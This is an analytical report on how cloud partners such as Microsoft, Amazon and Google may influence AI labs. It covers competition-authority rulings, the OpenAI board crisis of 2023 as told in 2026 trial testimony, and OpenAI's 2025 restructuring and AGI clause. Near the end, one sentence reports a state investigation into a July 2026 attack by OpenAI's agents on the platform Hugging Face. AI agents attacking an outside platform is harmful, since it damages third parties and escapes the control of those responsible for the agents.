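The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion in notes that could convert into non-voting shares. It could also consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and raise concerns with them. The CMA said that these rights, together with the compute and distribution contracts, could in principle contribute to material influence. But it did not need to settle the question, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%. The ruling is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked material influence.

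Two months later, in November 2024, the CMA did answer this question for Google, finding that it had no material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no right to appoint a director. It had consultation rights similar to Amazon's, but other investors held the same or similar rights and might want different things. None of the contracts required Google's consent to Anthropic's plans. Anthropic also had other sources of compute, distribution and money, including Amazon.

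The CMA also reviewed many internal documents. It found frequent contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, and no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy. This is better evidence of independence than the absence of a voting right, because the documents would probably have shown some sign of a partner regularly pressing for faster releases.

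The inquiry also covered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic told the CMA that, as far as it knew, no trustee had ever worked at Google. That makes it less likely that Google had captured the trust by placing its own people there. But trustees with no ties to Google could still worry about Anthropic losing access to Google's chips.

The ruling describes Anthropic as it was in 2024, before it promised to spend more than $120 billion with Google. The ruling also shows how easily outsiders can miss important terms. Google's consultation rights came from a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022, but the CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment.

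### Mistral and Inflection

Microsoft's deal with Mistral was much smaller. Microsoft invested €15 million, according to MLex, and agreed to supply compute and distribute Mistral's models. In a statement quoted by Malay Mail (2024), the CMA said it did not believe Microsoft had acquired material influence over Mistral. The law firm Linklaters' commentary *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* explains that the CMA did not think the agreements were significant enough to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. Renting compute from a big-tech company does not necessarily give that company influence in the legal sense.

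The CMA reached the opposite conclusion about control when Microsoft hired most of the core team at Inflection, an American AI developer. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* reports that the hires included Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and several leading engineers. Although Microsoft had not bought Inflection's shares, the CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired a business, because it had obtained the team's know-how and access to Inflection's intellectual property.

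The CMA then cleared the deal in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. Linklaters attributes this to Inflection's limited presence in the UK. A lab can therefore lose its leadership to a partner in a deal that a competition authority considers harmless to competition.

### Reviews in Germany and the European Union

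Germany's Federal Cartel Office announced in November 2023 that the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership was not subject to German merger control. It thought Microsoft had gained significant influence in 2019, but OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany then. The office said it would have to examine the partnership again if Microsoft increased its influence. A year later, it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but that it could not review the deal because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

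European Union law generally requires "decisive influence", which is harder to establish than the UK's "material influence". Fortune (2024) reported in May that the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership would avoid a formal EU investigation because it fell short of the definition of a takeover. In the Inflection case, seven member states asked the European Commission to review the deal, which the Commission considered a merger. They withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

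The German and British authorities both believed that Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, but neither could review it. Their power to review a deal depends partly on how much the lab sells in their country. A young lab may sell very little when it signs the contracts that make it dependent, so an authority may have no power to intervene until years after the partner has gained influence.

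### The FTC staff study

The FTC study began in January 2024, when the agency ordered the five companies in the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships to supply information. To protect trade secrets, staff combined or anonymised much of it, so they often attributed a contract term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. They stated that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

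Staff found that the cloud companies' rights to consult and control varied widely, and that the companies had used them to different extents. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. Such a director could hear about a conflict from both sides but would have only one vote on each board.

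At least one contract also required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those in its own API, so in effect the lab could not launch a new model through its own service first. The lab could still delay a model everywhere, as OpenAI could under its later promise to launch first on Azure. But if the rule covered small trials, the lab would lose the precaution of trying a model with a few of its own customers, whose use it can watch closely, before offering it more widely.

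The labs had promised to buy cloud services from their investors. According to public reports, Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its lab failed to pay, it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself, which would have made a threat to leave more believable. But the document dates from 2024 or earlier, when labs were buying much less capacity, which would have been easier to resell.

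The partners also had access to sensitive information about the labs, including, in some cases, their finances, customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One cloud company valued its partnership for the insight it gave into future demand for AI infrastructure. One document showed that a partner planned to train its own models on the output of its lab's models. Such access could help a partner build a replacement for the lab and judge how badly the lab needed a new model to sell.

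Staff warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it costly for a lab to change supplier. They discussed this in a separate section on "areas to watch", which also covered how the partnerships might affect access to compute and skilled workers, and how sensitive information might be used.

Two of the five commissioners objected to that section. Ferguson (2025) explained in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he voted to publish the report because the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about the industry or even about those partnerships, and told readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He wrote that the FTC had to avoid rushing to regulate AI while making sure that large companies did not control AI developers to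 protect themselves from competition. His objection weakens the report's warnings about switching costs, but not its descriptions of contract terms.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with Ferguson and also wanted to know whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers might contain terms or design requirements that restricted free speech in consumer products. An agency could investigate safety in the same way, by asking the companies for every clause that affects a lab's tests, safeguards or release dates, and for every message in which a partner asked to change any of them.

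### What findings about control reveal about safety

All five CMA reviews ended without action against the companies, but for different reasons:

| Deal and ruling | Finding on control | Why the review ended | Evidence on safety decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral, May 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger | Little, because the deal was small |
| Microsoft–Inflection, September 2024 | Microsoft acquired a business | No realistic prospect of serious harm to competition | None, although Microsoft took on the core team |
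| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | No conclusion | UK turnover and market share too small | None either way |
| Alphabet–Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger | Some evidence against pressure over releases |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | High material influence, but no de facto control | No recent change in the level of control | Microsoft could apply pressure, but no published example concerns safety |

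A partner can have leverage over a safety decision without controlling the lab. Suppose Halyard, the imaginary lab, chooses its own products, prices and customers. But once a year its safety committee wants to delay a model, its cloud company threatens to give the next batch of chips to another customer, and the committee backs down. The cloud company does not determine Halyard's commercial policy as a whole, so the CMA might well find no de facto control. If Halyard sold little in the UK, the CMA might be unable to review the deal.

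A partner can also gain control of a lab without weakening its safety governance. A cloud company might buy 60% of Halyard's votes and leave every safety decision to the committee. It would then have a controlling interest, and the CMA might block the purchase because it would harm rival AI companies.

Commercial policy and safety overlap, however, because decisions such as when to release a model involve both. The finding that Anthropic did not defer to Google is therefore moderate evidence that Google was not forcing early releases before November 2024. It is weaker evidence about plans the trustees or directors chose not to propose, since they may never have written down any they thought Google would dislike.

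The OpenAI ruling strongly supports the critics' premise that a supplier can do serious harm to a lab. It also gives some support to their premise that the lab's leaders give way, because Microsoft appears to have influenced some of OpenAI's commercial choices. But none of the published examples involves a safety test, a safeguard or a delayed model. The deleted passages might contain some, although the CMA had no particular reason to look for them.

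In December 2023 and again in May 2024, OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. At the time, it was arguing that Microsoft had no material influence over it. By September 2024, it was giving the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its potential sources of influence over the lab. OpenAI's earlier claim about safety work may still have been true, but the CMA did not rule on it.

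## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The CMA thought Microsoft had influenced the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and agreed within five days to take him back. Much more evidence came out in 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Most of the main people involved testified, and Musk's lawyers filed text messages between Altman and Microsoft's executives. But the witnesses were not neutral. Microsoft was a defendant, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*.

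### What each side could do

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Sutskever and these three voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

The directors had a clear right to fire Altman. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that they answered to no shareholders and could act without consulting investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. Piedmont Exedra reports his view that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive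 who is not advancing the mission.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. GeekWire's examples of such decisions do not include dismissing the chief executive.

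Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a podcast that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports his testimony that he had meant the technology, in which Microsoft would still have had a stake if OpenAI collapsed. But a collapse would have hurt Microsoft. It had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams, and Nadella told the court it had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reports.

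| Actor | Legal power | What it could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | Merging OpenAI with another lab, or letting it fail |
| Microsoft | No board vote, but a veto over mergers and changes of structure, and a licence to the technology | Hiring the staff, slowing the supply of compute, investing no more |
| Employees | None over the board | Resigning together |
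| Altman and Brockman | None once the board had removed them | Starting a rival, or taking staff to another company |
| Other investors | No board vote | Withholding future money, or abandoning a purchase of staff shares |

An employee share sale was already pending when the board acted, so many employees had a lot to lose if the dismissal damaged the company. The sale went ahead in February 2024.

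### From the dismissal to the return

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day.

On Friday, Murati called Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. An early report relayed by Confino had said Microsoft heard only a minute before the public. The board announced at noon that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers also left that day. In an email that weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

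On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft could fund it to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Smith wrote that the papers were ready to file on Monday, although NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* reports that Microsoft had already established the company by Saturday morning. Microsoft calculated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the unvested shares they would normally lose by leaving.

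That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Toner testified that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft might also have been able to block a merger with its approval rights.

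By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. In a statement that Microsoft (2023) published two days later, Altman said he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft because it was clearly the best path for him and the team.

On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Hundreds said they would go to Microsoft. Sutskever had changed his mind and now supported Altman's return. Nadella said Microsoft would welcome anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, and he called for changes to how the lab was governed.

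On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of the technology executive Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not rejoin the board until 2024, and he agreed to an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal. Meyer (2023) called the outcome "pretty ideal for Microsoft" in his headline.

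### Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors

Altman discussed the new board with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text message on the Tuesday. The names were blacked out when the messages first became public, but GeekWire later obtained a version in which most were legible. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and neither joined the board. He testified that he objected because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

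Microsoft did not get its way on every board candidate. Smith called Summers "mercurial" and too risky, but Altman was willing to accept him and asked the executives whether they could "live with it". Nadella asked to call Summers that night, and Summers got the seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, was elected to the board in March 2024.

GeekWire described Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". Nadella replied in court that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. He was legally right, because Microsoft had no power to appoint anyone. But Altman was negotiating his own return and evidently wanted Microsoft to be comfortable with the result. The messages are consistent with the CMA's finding that Microsoft's role was not decisive, but Microsoft still helped vet the people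 who would oversee its partner, even though it had no vote.

The executives' objections to Greene and Gordon were about competition. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to make sure it "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

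### Whether safety was the reason

Altman's return is strong evidence that OpenAI's safety governance was weak if the directors dismissed him to protect safety, but it is much less relevant if they had simply fallen out with him.

The best evidence of a safety motive is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote at the other directors' request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating a bad environment for developing safe AGI. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to make the discussions "disappear".

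Murati supplied many of the screenshots in the memo. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. But Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released it without review and had lied about this. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

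The directors testified mostly about honesty and oversight. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and thought the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner spoke of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's procedures, according to The Verge Today (2026). Both had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

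The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Sam Altman's dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that can't rely on what its chief executive says about safety reviews can't oversee safety, so the loss of trust was partly a safety problem. But no witness described an attempt to stop a particular dangerous model. The crisis therefore shows what happened when a board tried to remove a chief executive it distrusted, and the outcome may be different when a board tries to delay a release.

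Commercial pressure from Microsoft may have contributed to the distrust. In 2022, Altman told Murati that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving Microsoft's investments, according to her deposition. Confino relayed a report that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too quickly. But in the reported testimony, no director gave the revenue target as a reason for the dismissal.

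### The board's defence and its critics

The directors saw themselves as carrying out the purpose of the nonprofit structure. McCauley believed she had joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors", and she thought it could do its job only if the company's leaders kept it informed. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and said he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

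Critics think the directors misused a power they held on the public's behalf by putting the lab at risk without fully explaining their decision to its staff, its customers or the company that had paid for most of its work. Nadella called their conduct "amateur city". Murati, who accused Altman of "creating chaos", still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board to justify its decision. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. Fried and Reiter's worry about unelected directors who override investors also applies here.

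The board had reason to plan Altman's dismissal in secret, since he might have organised resistance if he had known. But that risk does not explain why the directors gave so few reasons for the dismissal afterwards.

### Why the board gave way

One explanation is that Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign believable. Employees who resign separately may end up at different companies, without their colleagues or the models they were building. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's employees together, under the same leaders, and it had the data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quotes the financial columnist Matt Levine, who pointed out that the board could keep legal control of OpenAI indefinitely, but that this would be pointless if everyone left for Microsoft.

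The plan to match employees' shares could have made an even bigger difference. Suppose an employee has unvested shares that will be worth $3 million if Altman returns and $1 million if he doesn't. Without a matching offer, resigning costs the employee $1 million, so the directors may suspect a bluff. If Microsoft replaces the shares at the higher value, the employee gains $2 million by leaving. But it is unclear how many employees knew about this plan when they signed the letter.

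Campbell's testimony suggests that the offer may also have won signatures from people who did not want to accept it. According to a press report republished by Sarkari Forms, she signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to safety.

A rival explanation is that the employees would have won without Microsoft. Researchers were resigning, and many others were threatening to, before Nadella announced his offer. Nadella also expected them to have alternatives. He testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and that the worst outcome would be for the staff to go to Microsoft's competitors. The pending share sale also gave employees a reason to want Altman back, even if they felt no loyalty to him. But anyone who left might miss the sale, which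 gave them a reason to stay, so the sale explains their anger better than their threat to resign.

The third explanation is that the board failed through its own mistakes. It gave Murati less than a day to prepare and lost her support almost at once. The directors had not agreed in advance on a permanent successor who could hold the company together. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he had relied on Murati's account of several incidents without speaking to the other people involved. Nadella complained that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. If the directors had given employees the evidence in the memo and a chief executive they respected, fewer might have signed the letter,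 even with jobs on offer at Microsoft.

All three probably contributed. The board lost the employees' support by staying silent, and the employees had good job prospects elsewhere. Microsoft then made it easier for them to leave together within days.

### The crisis without Microsoft

The first two answers on the four-part test are clear. The board had the power to dismiss Altman and used it, but could not make the decision last. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors were a majority and could legally have stayed. They gave way because staying would have left them governing a company with almost no staff.

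It is much less certain that the employees would have held out without Microsoft. If Microsoft had still supplied OpenAI's compute without offering anyone a job, Altman could have tried to start a new company, but it would have needed investors, chips and months of work to rebuild what OpenAI already had. Some employees would have left for Google or elsewhere, and others would probably have waited to see what happened. The board would have had weeks instead of days to explain itself and find a successor. It might still have lost, since it had already alienated most of the people it needed.

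A company can also offer jobs to a lab's staff without the lab depending on it. Google could have offered to hire everyone at OpenAI even if the lab had never rented Google chips. But Microsoft's offer was more powerful because, through the partnership, it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and data centres that ran it. To that extent, dependence on Microsoft weakened the board.

The more direct threat would have been to cut off OpenAI's compute. In 2023, Confino called this Microsoft's "trump card", but none of the reported testimony or messages shows Microsoft threatening to use it. Nadella also denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. The directors may still have thought about the risk of losing compute, but there is no good evidence that they did.

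The crisis therefore meets the first two parts of the test and may meet the third. Microsoft probably made the board's defeat faster and more likely, but the evidence does not show that the board would have won without Microsoft's involvement.

It is also hard to say whether safety suffered. Campbell testified that OpenAI became more focused on products during her years there, and in 2024 the company disbanded two teams working on long-term safety. The old directors might have resisted these changes, but nobody has shown that Altman's return caused them, or that it led OpenAI to skip a particular test. Refusing to reinstate Altman could have been worse for safety if, as Campbell feared, most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, where OpenAI's board would have had no authority over them.

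## What OpenAI's restructurings did to the nonprofit's powers

The nonprofit board that dismissed Altman in 2023 governed OpenAI's business directly. Today's OpenAI Foundation owns much more of the company but has narrower powers over it. Most of this change came in the October 2025 recapitalisation, when investors exchanged capped claims on OpenAI's profits for ordinary shares. Microsoft had to agree to the deal, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not opposing it.

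### From running the business to choosing its directors

According to Aprill and colleagues, OpenAI's old structure capped investors' returns, with lower caps for later investors, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors in the subsidiary where Microsoft held its stake to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but that it would still remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes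 this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

| Power | Before 2023 | After October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing directors | The nonprofit's board ran the business itself | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them; stockholders can also remove some | Unchanged |
| Ownership share | Undisclosed; reportedly about 2% in 2023 | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares | Probably about 22%, plus the warrant |
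| Caps on investors' returns | Yes, with any excess going to the nonprofit | None | None |
| Stopping a release | The board could do it directly | The Foundation's safety committee can do it | Unchanged |
| Oversight by attorneys general | General powers over charities | The same, plus specific written commitments | Unchanged |

Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets stockholders remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes just after the recapitalisation would have required about 90% of the other shares (66.7 ÷ 74), which was impossible without Microsoft's 27%. Microsoft could not remove anyone by itself, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

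New investors are changing these proportions. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's share fell to about 22%. The Foundation keeps the right to appoint directors whatever its stake, because that right comes from its special shares. But once investors who arrived after the recapitalisation own about 37% of the company, the other stockholders could reach two-thirds without the Foundation or Microsoft. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock-market listing, which would bring that point closer.

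### What the attorneys general bound OpenAI to

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Under Delaware law she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Her office issued a "statement of no objection" in return for OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with California that contained much the same commitments.

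These documents include both the committee's power to halt a release and the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The memorandum also requires the company to sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the company released a model against the committee's decision, it would therefore break a contract as well as its own policy. But the exact scope of this right depends on earlier practice and on a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

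Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI also has to:

- give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its special shares, and pay for experts to advise the attorney general on these changes;
- supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, with the Foundation's board settling any disagreement about what those are;
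- keep a majority of independent directors on the company's board;
- publish a report every year on the company's progress towards its mission;
- make senior company staff available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and certain Foundation directors twice a year.

Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. This makes the agreement's commitments stronger than those in a published safety policy.

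The restructuring terms still leave OpenAI's directors a lot of freedom. An attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change but cannot veto it, and would have to go to court to stop it. The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent. The Foundation's board may even decide to give up the special shares.

The partners are not parties to the agreement. The directors' duty to consider only the mission still offers some protection against pressure from partners, because directors may not approve an unsafe release to protect stockholders' money. But a director could argue that losing a partner's chips would damage the mission itself, much as executives argued in 2023 that losing Altman would.

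The wording of the mission matters for the same reason. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published a year after the deal, complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement, but Delaware's account of the mission includes "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The page also claims that the memorandum requires OpenAI to give the safety committee adequate staff and resources, but the memorandum contains no such term. If its board chose to, the Foundation could use its right to the company's staff to support the committee.

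According to the same page, California's attorney general is investigating a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation will be an early test of how closely the state watches OpenAI, whichever legal powers it relies on.

### A large stake in place of unlimited profits

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the recapitalisation in *Built to benefit everyone*. He wrote that the Foundation still controlled the company and that its stake, then worth about $130 billion, made it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. The Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to reducing the risks of AI.

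Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of V to its owners, and the old caps would have limited all investors together to C. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small earlier stake and the new warrant, it would receive:

old structure: V − C if V is greater than C, otherwise nothing
new structure: 0.26 × V

The nonprofit would get the same amount under either structure when V is C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times the caps. If the caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old structure but only $1.3 trillion under the new one. The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received from an extreme success in exchange for a share of smaller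 ones.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real numbers, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. Transformer reported the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, because the nonprofit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well.

The warrant returns part of that claim. If the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards the Foundation for speed and might bias the safety committee's decisions about releases. Directors would not receive the money personally, but they might hesitate to slow the growth that funds the Foundation's charitable work. That pressure would exist even if OpenAI did not rely on partners for data centres.

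### The AGI clause

OpenAI also gave up the power to withhold AGI from Microsoft. In 2019 it announced that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which implied that Microsoft would have no right to AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern. This meant the nonprofit could keep AGI off the market if it thought that was best for humanity, even if Microsoft wanted to sell it.

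The difficulty was deciding when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work, which leaves much open to dispute. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, relays a report that the companies' 2023 contract used a financial test instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

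If the report about the contract is right, the nonprofit's board could not have used the clause freely, although press accounts often describe it as a power the board could use alone. A system that was dangerous but not yet very profitable would not have met the test, however alarmed the directors were. The report came from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the companies had not disclosed the contract itself.

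| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI, reportedly subject to the profit test | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Only before AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to secret research methods | Only before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned |
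| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Not announced | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, whatever happens to the technology |

Under the October 2025 terms, which OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint announcement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but doing so would no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models. This comes close to hollowing out by contract, because OpenAI kept the formal power but that power lost its most important effect.

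In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, both announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, both inferred from this phrase that the clause no longer applied. They are probably right about the payments, but the announcement did not mention the panel or the rights to research methods, so the clause may still apply to those.

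Even though the AGI clause was vague, removing it could be worth money to Microsoft. Suppose Microsoft expected its rights to later models to be worth $50 billion, and thought there was a one in ten chance that OpenAI could declare AGI and win the resulting lawsuit. Removing the clause would then be worth about $5 billion to Microsoft, on average. Microsoft wanted to change the clause when it negotiated over its consent to the restructuring, which suggests that it took the risk seriously. OpenAI got that consent in return for the change.

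OpenAI therefore lost mainly bargaining power when it traded the clause away, since the nonprofit did not need the clause to halt a dangerous model. The clause also existed only because OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft, which gave Microsoft the rights that the clause could end.

The change creates one problem for safety. Microsoft may now use models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies have not explained who decides what is appropriate. The safety committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies it controls, but not over Microsoft. If the committee halted a model that Microsoft already had rights to, the announced terms do not specify whether Microsoft could still offer it.

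### Who wanted the restructuring

Microsoft hindered the recapitalisation more than it drove it. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits had complicated the plans, and that the two companies had to reach a provisional agreement in September 2025 before OpenAI could go ahead. In published accounts of the bargaining, OpenAI proposed the plan and Microsoft responded to it.

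OpenAI's managers wanted the change so they could raise money more easily. In May 2025 they called the capped structure "complex" and argued that it had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when many were competing. That September, OpenAI said the recapitalisation would let it raise the capital its mission required. New investors wanted the change too, and SoftBank had made part of its investment depend on it. OpenAI raised $122 billion a few months afterwards, which suggests its managers were right about what investors would pay for.

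OpenAI would probably have removed the profit caps even without Microsoft, because it would still have needed huge sums and new investors would still have preferred ordinary shares. But most of that money was for compute, so OpenAI's need for what the cloud companies sell was an important cause of the restructuring. Microsoft's power to refuse consent helps explain the size of its stake and the change to the AGI clause, but not the plan to end the nonprofit's control, which management proposed and the attorneys general stopped.

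### The same people on both boards

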